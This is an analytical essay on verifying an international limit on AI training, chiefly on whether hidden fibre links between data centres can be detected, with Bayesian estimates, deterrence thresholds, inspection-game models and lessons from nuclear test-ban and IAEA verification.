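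Inspectors also need a stated reason and access to the site. No agreement permits "fishing expeditions", according to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), and the inspected party has to issue visas and provide transport. The resulting delay would matter little for a building full of centrifuges, but a technician can unplug a fibre in seconds. Inspectors looking for a link should therefore start with evidence that is hard to change quickly, such as installed equipment, holes in the wall and people's memories. Baker and colleagues suggest adapting the IAEA's practice of checking buildings against their design plans, which might reveal a fibre entry that the site left off its list. Scher and Thiergart consider it highly feasible for international inspectors to interview AI staff in neutral places, with guarantees of safety.

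The operator might refuse the inspection. The National Academies expected other countries to see a refusal as an admission of guilt if the accuser had made a serious case. They wrote that Israel's refusal to allow meaningful inspections at its Dimona site removed any remaining doubt about its nuclear programme, though the United States already knew about the plutonium reactor there. An AI company may have innocent reasons to refuse. *When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, points out that every extra measure of assurance can expose valuable information. If 60 per cent of guilty operators and 10 per cent of innocent ones would refuse, a refusal raises the probability of a link from 11 to 43 per cent. That would justify pressing for access, but it is much weaker evidence than an admission.

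### What a quiet year is worth

Now suppose the verifier has a specific reason to suspect A and B and puts the chance of a leased link between them at 10 per cent. A year passes without an alarm. This would happen 46.4 per cent of the time with a link and 95 per cent of the time without one, so the posterior is

0.10 × 0.464 ÷ (0.10 × 0.464 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.051

The suspicion has only halved, to about 5.1 per cent. For a new trench, where the alarm probability is 87.5 per cent, the same year without alarms would reduce it from 10 to 1.4 per cent. The absence of alarms is therefore fairly good evidence against a new trench between the sites but rather poor evidence against a leased link.

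These figures assume that the verifier searched. If the carriers never supplied their records, the verifier can't count the lack of an alarm from those records in A and B's favour. Without that source the posterior is about 6 per cent, and the missing records may themselves be suspicious. A log of unanswered requests and inspections cut short by inspectors is therefore part of the evidence.

Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, lists the possible explanations when a monitoring network reports no nuclear test on a day when a government says there was one. The explosion may have been too small for the network to detect, the analysts may have missed it, or it may never have happened. Equivalent explanations apply when a search finds no link between A and B. Low-communication training over the sites' ordinary internet connections is below the threshold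 of a search for a 1.6 Tbit/s link, so a year without an alarm is almost no evidence that such training didn't happen.

Silence is stronger evidence that nothing is hidden when the other side helps with the search. After South Africa announced that it had dismantled its nuclear weapons, it gave the IAEA a history of the programme, a list of the people involved, production records and access to any relevant location. The agency recalculated the enrichment plant's daily output and concluded that it had no evidence of undeclared material. Some uncertainty remained even with this cooperation, which few verifiers will get. The National Academies put the uncertainty at less than 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, about 5 per cent of the declared stock. The IAEA considers 25 kg enough for a first weapon.

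### Three years of searching

If the link stays in place and the verifier repeats the full search every year, the chance of at least one alarm keeps rising. How fast depends on whether the quality of the concealment changes. If every year is a fresh draw, the chance of three quiet years is 0.464³, and the alarm probability is 90.0 per cent. If well-run concealment stays well run, the two cases in the two-state model have to remain separate:

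1 − (0.731³ + 0.196³) ÷ 2 = 0.801

The total is then 80.1 per cent, so the chance of missing the link is twice as high. This is because the links still undetected after the first year are mostly well hidden.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a first alarm, fresh draw each year | 53.6% | 53.6% | 53.6% | 90.0% |
| Chance of a first alarm, quality never changes | 53.6% | 38.2% | 30.5% | 80.1% |

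(Each yearly figure is the chance of an alarm given that none has come before.)

The quality of the concealment probably carries over from year to year but sometimes changes, for example when experienced staff leave, a new manager at the carrier asks about an odd account, or the violator gets careless after two quiet years. If it has a 20 per cent chance each year of switching from good to bad or from bad to good, the chance of detection over three years is 84.9 per cent. Three quiet years would reduce an initial suspicion of 10 per cent to 1.3 per cent if the quality is drawn afresh each year, and to 2.5 per cent if it never changes.

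A verifier can also make each year's search more independent of earlier ones by using new analysts, questioning different carriers and changing what inspectors examine without notice. A good concealment team has little to worry about if the verifier asks the same carriers the same questions every January.

### Alarms that come after the training run

A three-year detection probability is of limited use if training takes 100 days. If the lease takes three months to arrange and the run starts immediately afterwards, the run ends about 190 days after the first work on the link. Assuming that, for a given quality of concealment, alarms are equally likely at any time of year, the chance of one before the run ends is about 36 per cent. If following up an alarm takes two months, the verifier has only about a 22 per cent chance of confirming the link before the first run ends, roughly half the 42.9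 per cent for the whole year.

Closing the link after the training run ends will not take the trained model away from the violator, and copies may already be elsewhere. In the worked example the link operates for a year, so a late detection could still prevent a second or third run. It could also lead to penalties, and other governments could learn that their rival has a more capable model than they thought. Secret nuclear facilities often stayed hidden for two to six years, but a nuclear programme usually needed many years to produce a weapon. A verifier that took two to six years to find a link would nearly always find it after the training had ended.

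Some evidence lasts longer than the link. The carrier may keep invoices and order forms, and engineers remember what they built. A rule that carriers keep such records for, say, five years would cost little and would improve the chance of a late detection, but it would not make detection earlier.

### How much evidence is enough

The verifier can change the number of alarms by changing its rules. The standard rule in this table is the one used so far. The strict and loose rules are illustrative alternatives that use the same five sources.

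| Rule | Alarm probability for a lease | False alarm probability | True alarms a year | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 35% | 1% | 0.35 | 5 | 6.6% |
| Standard | 53.6% | 5% | 0.54 | 25 | 2.1% |
| Loose | 70% | 15% | 0.70 | 75 | 0.9% |

Moving from the strict rule to the standard one adds about 107 false alarms for every extra true one. Moving from the standard rule to the loose one adds about 300. O'Neill plots this trade-off as a curve, with the probability of a false alarm on the horizontal axis and the probability of a correct accusation on the vertical axis. Changing the rule moves the verifier along the curve, but only better evidence can raise the curve. His example is a test ban under which inspectors drill for radioactivity whenever seismometers suggest an explosion. Drilling nearly eliminates false alarms, although the system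 may still miss some explosions.

Where to stop depends on the harm that each mistake does. Rearranging O'Neill's condition for making an accusation gives a simple rule: act if

posterior > F ÷ (F + M)

where *F* is the harm from acting against an innocent party and *M* is the harm from failing to act against a guilty one. The same rule gives different standards of proof for different actions. An analyst who rechecks a record wrongly loses a day, so a 2 per cent suspicion is plenty. At 11 per cent, a challenge inspection is worthwhile if missing a link would do at least eight times as much harm as a needless visit. For a public accusation, *F* may be larger than *M*. At 91 per cent, accusing is still the better choice unless a false accusation would do more than about ten times the harm of a missed link.

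Missed links and false alarms harm different parties. A missed link harms governments that respect the cap, because they fall behind without knowing it. Most false alarms harm the operators of innocent sites, through lost staff time, interrupted traffic and exposed secrets. A country that hosts 400 of the 500 pairs would receive about 20 of the 25 false alarms each year and would prefer the strict rule, whereas a rival with few sites would prefer the loose one. A false public accusation also hurts the accuser, whom others may not believe next time, and could give the accused country a reason to leave the agreement.

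Domestic politics may push the other way. War on the Rocks notes that opponents at home can use any leftover uncertainty to demand more assurance. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) argues that the best design for a verification system depends on the verifier's estimate of the chance that its partner can be deterred. Parties who disagree about that chance will also disagree about the rules, so they would do well to settle the thresholds before there is a particular country to accuse.

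### Evidence that only one government can see

In February 2026, the American official Thomas DiNanno accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test more than five years earlier, on 22 June 2020. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls it the first direct American accusation that China had broken its obligations under the test ban treaty, which both countries have signed but neither has ratified. DiNanno gave no further details at first, although a former senior official told CNN, in a story carried by KRDO, that the American government had declassified information about the test.

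The treaty's monitoring organisation, CTBTO (2026), responded the same day that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test. Eleven days later another American official, Christopher Yeaw, described a magnitude 2.75 signal that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded 720 km from China's Lop Nur test site. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*. In a second statement, CTBTO (2026) confirmed two very small events 12 seconds apart, but said it could not assess their cause with confidence from this data alone. Its network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller.

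These positions conflict less than they seem to. DiNanno alleged that China had muffled the blast by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Liang cites an American study which found that this could make an explosion in rock look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a 400-ton test might look like one of 10 to 20 tons. We would therefore expect the network to detect no test whether or not one took place.

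Outside experts could not settle it either. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a signal with some features of an explosion but warned that an earthquake can produce a similar pattern, especially when the data come from a single station. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no conclusive evidence for or against a test. On-site inspections might have helped, but the treaty allows them only once it is in force, which requires nine more ratifications. China denied the test and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own testing. The two governments were still discussing the matter confidentially in September, according to Kommersant's *WSJ*, which relays The Wall Street Journal. The United States had proposed placing radiation detectors and seismic instruments to monitor future tests.

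The same gap could easily arise over A and B. After the first three follow-up steps, everyone puts the chance of a link at 11 per cent. One government also has an intercepted conversation with a likelihood ratio of 50, which raises its own estimate to 86 per cent. It tells the international verifier that it is sure but can't say why. The verifier has to estimate how often this government would make such a claim if there were no link. If the answer is 30 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent if there were one, the claim has a likelihood ratio of only 3, and the verifier's estimate rises to 27 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly from the evidence they have. The claim would be even weaker evidence if the government had an obvious motive to accuse its rival.

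Chayes (2021), in *Arms Control and Verification*, observes that as multilateral treaties replaced bilateral ones, external organisations took over verification from the parties, which raised doubts about the organisations' objectivity and competence. A government that has seen the intercept may mistake the verifier's lack of evidence for timidity or bias.

The National Academies were not very worried about this problem in the nuclear case. They thought a government could protect its secret source by pointing to commercial satellite photographs of the suspect site, or by sharing classified material privately with other states. A leased wavelength can't be photographed, but the government could use its secret to tell the verifier where to look, for example by naming the exchange building and the month the order began. The carrier's order form would then be evidence that anyone could examine,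 unless the carrier had falsified it. A witness would be better still, because if a technician reported directly to the coalition, it wouldn't have to take one government's word. The draft by Scher and colleagues protects whistleblowers who report either to a single party or to the coalition as a whole.

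## Checking whether the probability deters, and where to spend next

A verifier would rather prevent a hidden link than find one. A government considering cheating will be deterred only if it expects to lose by it, which depends on the stakes as well as the chance of detection.

Suppose an undetected link is worth *G* to the violator, a confirmed detection costs it *L*, and hiding the link costs *C* whatever happens. If *P* is the chance of confirmed detection, the violator expects to gain

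(1 − P) × G − P × L − C

This is positive, so cheating pays, when

P < (G − C) ÷ (G + L)

*P* has to be the chance of confirmed detection, because an alarm that never leads to usable evidence is unlikely to bring much of a penalty.

With illustrative values of 100 for both *G* and *L* and 10 for *C*, the threshold is 90 ÷ 200, or 45 per cent. The estimate for leased carrier capacity is 42.9 per cent, just too low to deter. If *C* were 30, the threshold would fall to 35 per cent and the same verification would be enough. Delay can lower the threshold even more. If *C* stays at 10 but the link takes a year longer to set up, and rivals catch up enough in that year to halve *G*, the threshold falls to 40 ÷ 150, or about 27 per cent.

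These points have no fixed dollar value. If *G* were $160 million, a tenth of what the two sites cost, one point would be worth $1.6 million. The earlier cost estimates, including secrecy and delay, would then be about 2 to 11 points for a lease, 3 to 14 for dark fibre and 13 to 42 for a trench. The table uses 10 points each for a lease and dark fibre and 30 for a trench, and assumes that follow-up confirms 80 per cent of true alarms on every route.

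| Concealment route | Confirmed detection | Cost of concealment | Threshold | Violator's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New trench | 70.0% | 30 | 35% | −70 |
| Existing conduit or dark fibre | 53.5% | 10 | 45% | −17 |
| Leased carrier capacity | 42.9% | 10 | 45% | +4 |

If *G* were as large as the cost of the sites, even the most expensive lease would lower the threshold by only about one percentage point, to almost 50 per cent. The cost of concealment therefore helps the verifier significantly only when the gain is fairly modest.

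The chance of detecting the lease is so close to the deterrence threshold that the estimate can't show whether a violator would be deterred. In the earlier simulation, nine in ten of the totals for alarms fell between 37 and 74 per cent, which corresponds to 30 to 59 per cent for confirmed detection. The average also combines violators with very different prospects. One that hides its lease well faces a 21.5 per cent chance of confirmed detection and expects to gain 47 points, while one that hides it badly faces a 64.3 per cent chance and expects to lose 39. The verification would therefore mostly deter governments that are bad at concealment, and only if they know they are bad at it.

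### What the nuclear targets imply about penalties

Listner and colleagues apply much the same test to secret nuclear programmes. Experts grade every step of a route from 0 to 3 for technical difficulty, time and cost, and a worse total reduces the value to the state of succeeding by that route. This reduction takes the place of a separate term for the cost of concealment.

In a later article in the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management's *Journal of Nuclear Materials Management*, the same team defines a route's performance target as the lowest detection probability that deters a state from taking it. They invented a state with 2,060 plausible routes to weapons-usable material and studied 21 of them. They set the target for the most attractive route at 90 per cent, which the IAEA has considered sufficient at the most sensitive nuclear facilities. The targets for the other routes depend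 on how attractive each is, down to 64 per cent for the least attractive.

A target of 90 per cent makes sense in this model only if the state loses one-ninth as much from being caught as it gains from success, which is a rather pessimistic assumption about international penalties. If that ratio applied to A and B, *L* would be about 11 and the threshold for a lease would be 81 per cent. The verifier would still deter a trench, but neither of the other routes.

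### Assumptions behind the threshold

The formula treats a 50 per cent chance of losing 100 points as equal to a certain loss of 50. Many governments would find the gamble worse. For a government that counts losses double, the threshold for the lease is 30 per cent, so the present verification would deter it. A government that already expects to lose a race may instead take a gamble that will probably fail.

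It also assumes that somebody imposes the penalty. If the violator thinks there is only an even chance of that, perhaps because it can veto sanctions or its trading partners won't join them, *L* is effectively 50 and the threshold rises to 60 per cent. Evidence that the verifier can show to everyone therefore helps to deter violations as well as settle disputes. Raising *L* from 100 to 110 would be just enough for a 42.9 per cent chance of detection to deter the average violator. To deter one that hides its lease well, *L* would have to be about 320.

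A violator keeps any model it trained before it was caught, but the expected gain of 4 points assumes that it loses its gain when caught. The verifier has only about a 22 per cent chance of confirming the lease before the first 100-day run ends. If the violator wants only that run, it keeps the gain 78 per cent of the time and incurs the penalty 42.9 per cent of the time. Its expected gain is then 78 − 42.9 − 10, or about 25 points. Faster follow-up would improve deterrence in this case even if it confirmed no additional links.

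False alarms weaken deterrence slightly because they make compliance less attractive. Listner and colleagues account for this by giving a compliant state a small expected loss. If an honest operator loses 20 points from a false alarm, and 5 per cent of unlinked pairs have one each year, a compliant operator loses 1 point on average and the threshold for the lease rises from 45 to 45.5 per cent. The effect would be larger if false alarms often led to public accusations.

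### The violator chooses after seeing the plan

A treaty's verification rules are mostly public, so a violator can compare the three routes before it commits to one. The verifier should therefore judge a plan by the violator's best remaining option.

Suppose the verifier spends its next budget on better satellite images of trenches. Imagery would trigger an alarm for 80 per cent of well-hidden trenches and all badly hidden ones, and the chance of confirmed detection for a trench would rise from 70.0 to 76.8 per cent. This would make no difference to the violator, who was going to lease a link rather than dig a trench. The table compares this purchase with two others, again with illustrative inputs.

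| Plan | Trench | Existing conduit or dark fibre | Lease | Violator's best expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present verification | 70.0% | 53.5% | 42.9% | +4 |
| Better imagery of trenches | 76.8% | 53.5% | 42.9% | +4 |
| Better carrier records | 70.0% | 53.5% | 52.5% | −15 |
| Inspect all 20 fibre entries | 75.7% | 69.6% | 51.4% | −13 |
| Better records and all 20 entries | 75.7% | 69.6% | 57.2% | −24 |

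Better carrier records would, on their own, reveal 50 per cent of leases instead of 25. They would reveal 20 per cent of well-hidden leases and 80 per cent of badly hidden ones. The two-state model then gives an alarm probability of 38.4 per cent for well-hidden leases and 92.9 per cent for badly hidden ones, and an average probability of confirmed detection of 52.5 per cent.

After that purchase, the lease is almost as likely to be detected as existing conduit or dark fibre, which is at 53.5 per cent. If the verifier kept spending only on carrier records, the violator would soon switch to dark fibre. Even perfect records could lower the violator's best expected gain only from −15 to −17, so the next round of spending has to cover both routes.

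Inspecting all 20 fibre entries helps against both leased and private fibre, since the signal has to leave the building whoever owns the fibre. The inputs for well-hidden and badly hidden links are 20 and 80 per cent for a lease, and 65 and 95 per cent for private fibre. Inspection might be the better first purchase, because it does almost as much as better records against leases and far more against dark fibre. If the inspectors are already at the site, the extra 10 entries may take only another day or two, whereas getting carriers in many countries to open their order books could take years of negotiation.

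None of these plans deters a violator that can count on hiding its lease well. Even with better records and full inspections, it faces a 36 per cent chance of confirmed detection and expects to gain about 18 points. If a slower start halved *G*, the violator would be deterred, because the threshold would fall to 27 per cent, below the 31 per cent that better records alone achieve against a well-hidden lease. Barring carriers from connecting a registered site until the verifier has cleared the order might cause some of this delay, though probably not where the government controls the carrier.

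The INMM article describes software that automates this kind of choice. The software raises the limit on the inspectors' spending step by step and works out both sides' best strategies at each level. The verifier can then pick the cheapest plan that makes compliance the state's best choice. The results depended heavily on the assumed chance of detecting clandestine activities, the input nobody can measure well.

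Inspectors also have to divide their effort among countries. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011) models this as a game with many players and focuses on the conditions for deterring violations. It argues for a formal calculation partly because the nuclear non-proliferation treaty originally stressed objectivity. Dividing effort equally among the 500 pairs of AI sites would be wasteful. An operator for whom the link is worth only 60 points has a threshold of 31 per cent, so the present checks already deter it, and some of the inspectors' time could go to pairs whose operators have more to gain. Those operators will object, and a published formula may be easier to defend than an official's judgement.

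### Inspection games

If inspectors always visited, the operator would comply and the visits would seem a waste of money, but if they never visited, the operator would cheat. Since neither policy is stable, the solution is to inspect at random. Mathematicians call this kind of contest an inspection game. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) traces the subject to work by Dresher in 1962 and Kuhn in 1963, prompted by the need to monitor Cold War arms control agreements. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the aim as finding the best inspection scheme against someone who breaks the rules strategically, and ideally a scheme that makes them comply.

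For a single visit that always finds the link, the violator is indifferent when the inspection probability is (G − C) ÷ (G + L), the same threshold as before. Repeated visits are more complicated because the violator can count them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves the case in which inspectors have fewer visits than periods to cover.

Suppose a hidden training run fits into one quarter of a year, a visit in that quarter always finds the link, the penalty equals the gain, and concealment costs nothing. With one visit a year, the best schedule gives each of the first three quarters a 20 per cent chance of the visit and the last quarter a 40 per cent chance. The violator can then expect 60 per cent of the full gain. That share falls to 27 per cent with two visits, 7 per cent with three, and zero with four.

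The inspectors do better if they can commit in advance to a random schedule, announcing the probabilities but not the dates. They could do this with a randomising device that both sides can check. In von Stengel's model, the violator then obeys the rules until the visits run out, and cheats immediately afterwards. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes this kind of commitment as a natural fit for inspections.

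The treaty draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year has this weakness, because a party that has received all 20 knows that no more will come until the limit resets. For routine visits, the verifier can avoid it by pooling the sites. If it can make 500 visits a year for 500 pairs, it draws 125 pairs at random each quarter from the whole list, including those it has just visited. This takes no more visits than visiting each pair once a year, but any operator could be visited in any quarter, and the violator's expected gain falls from 60 to 50 per cent.

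Real inspectors often fail to recognise what they see. Under the present plan, a visit to the right site has only a 25 per cent chance of raising an alarm about a leased link, so quarterly visits would deter far less than they do in the model.

According to Avenhaus, a model of ticket checks on public transport can be used to decide how much effort inspectors should spend, whereas a very general model of arms control mainly provides insight into the problem. The games above are closer to the arms control model. They give good reasons to make visits unpredictable and to avoid letting a quota run out, but the exact percentages depend on payoffs that nobody knows.

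### Cheats who don't want to be caught

Cryptographers use a similar idea when they study how parties who distrust each other can compute something together from their private data. Traditionally, they assumed that parties would either follow the rules but snoop, or do anything. Protection against the first type was fast but weak, and protection against the second was usually too slow to use. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell proposed a third type, the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but would rather not be caught.

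Aumann and Lindell's protocols guarantee that the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with at least a stated probability, called the deterrence factor. In the basic version, one party sends two scrambled copies of the computation and the other opens one at random to check it. Someone who tampers with one copy has a 50 per cent chance of being caught. With ten copies, the deterrence factor rises to 90 per cent. Aumann and Lindell acknowledge that an attempt to cheat may still succeed.

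The factor, like the alarm probability for A and B, is conditional on cheating. An adversary who cheats one time in a hundred can be caught at most one time in a hundred overall, however good the protocol is.

Some designers of verification systems for AI data centres now plan for covert adversaries, meaning governments that want to stay inside an agreement and so have to avoid being caught even once. A government that openly attacks a monitoring system can instead try as often as it likes. Random checks can be very effective against covert adversaries. If a forbidden training run consists of 5,000 separate jobs and auditors can reliably check a random one in every thousand, the chance that they check at least one forbidden job is 1 − 0.999^5000, or 99.3 per cent.

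A hidden link gives the verifier much less to sample. The violator arranges the lease once, and if the paperwork looks innocent at the first check, it will probably look innocent at later ones. The cryptographic protocols also never accuse an honest party, whereas most alarms about fibre are false. The covert-adversary model is useful for A and B mainly as a reminder that the verifier doesn't need certainty, but it can't give them the 99 per cent chance of detection that random checks of computing jobs might achieve.

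### Why a government might cheat anyway

A government acts on its own estimate of *P*, which may be wrong. If it believes the chance of confirmed detection is 30 per cent when better records have raised it to 52.5, it expects to gain 30 points and cheats, though on average it will lose 15. The verifier may catch it, but deterrence has still failed. Secret methods have the same problem. Without the contribution from intelligence, confirmed detection for a lease would be 36 per cent instead of 42.9, and that may be the figure a violator sees if it doesn't know what the agencies can do. (It may also imagine that they can do far more than they really can.)

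The verifier can correct underestimates of the chance of detection by publishing the results of blind field tests. This would deter cheating on routes where the tests go well, but it would also reveal the routes where they go badly, so the verifier should probably fix the weakest route before publishing. It can safely publish the probability of an inspection, as in the games above, while keeping secret which sites and carriers it will choose.

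*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* discusses how states respond to the perceived balance between concealment and detection. States may build in secret when they think concealment is ahead. If they think detection is ahead, they tend to develop only what the law allows, or they race for the weapon openly if getting it matters more to them than avoiding detection. A sudden improvement in detection can also push a state with a secret programme to pause it, abandon it or start racing. For A and B, the equivalent of racing would be to leave the agreement and link the sites openly, which better detection would not prevent.

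A government might also think a lead in AI is worth more than any likely penalty. If *G* is 300 and *L* is still 100, the threshold for a lease is 72.5 per cent, well above anything in the tables for that route. If *G* is 1,000, the threshold is 90 per cent. I don't think any plausible search for fibre reaches that level, so deterrence would need larger penalties or an agreement that makes the lead less valuable.

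Fear of a rival has a similar effect. If a government thinks its rival is already cheating and expects to lose 50 points by complying alone, cheating is its better option whenever *P* is below (100 − 10 + 50) ÷ 200, or 70 per cent. Verification that reassures each side about the other could therefore deter both more than the detection probabilities alone imply.

A violator may not need a fast link, which is the most awkward objection to searching for one. It could use low-communication training over the sites' ordinary internet connections and accept the lower efficiency. At the 80 per cent efficiency in Rahman's two-cluster simulation, the gain over a single site is 60 points instead of 100, assuming that the gain is proportional to the extra computation. If we deduct 2 points for concealment and assume a 10 per cent chance of confirmed detection (both figures are illustrative), the violator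 expects a gain of 54 points, less an expected penalty of 10 and the 2 for concealment, which leaves 42.

That is ten times the expected gain from a lease, even before the verifier improves its carrier records. The lease would be the better choice only if efficiency fell below about 59 per cent. A good search for fast links still has some value because it limits the violator's gain to 60. But deterring low-communication training would require a 36 per cent chance of confirmed detection, and carrier records, satellite images and fibre inspections could contribute hardly any of that.
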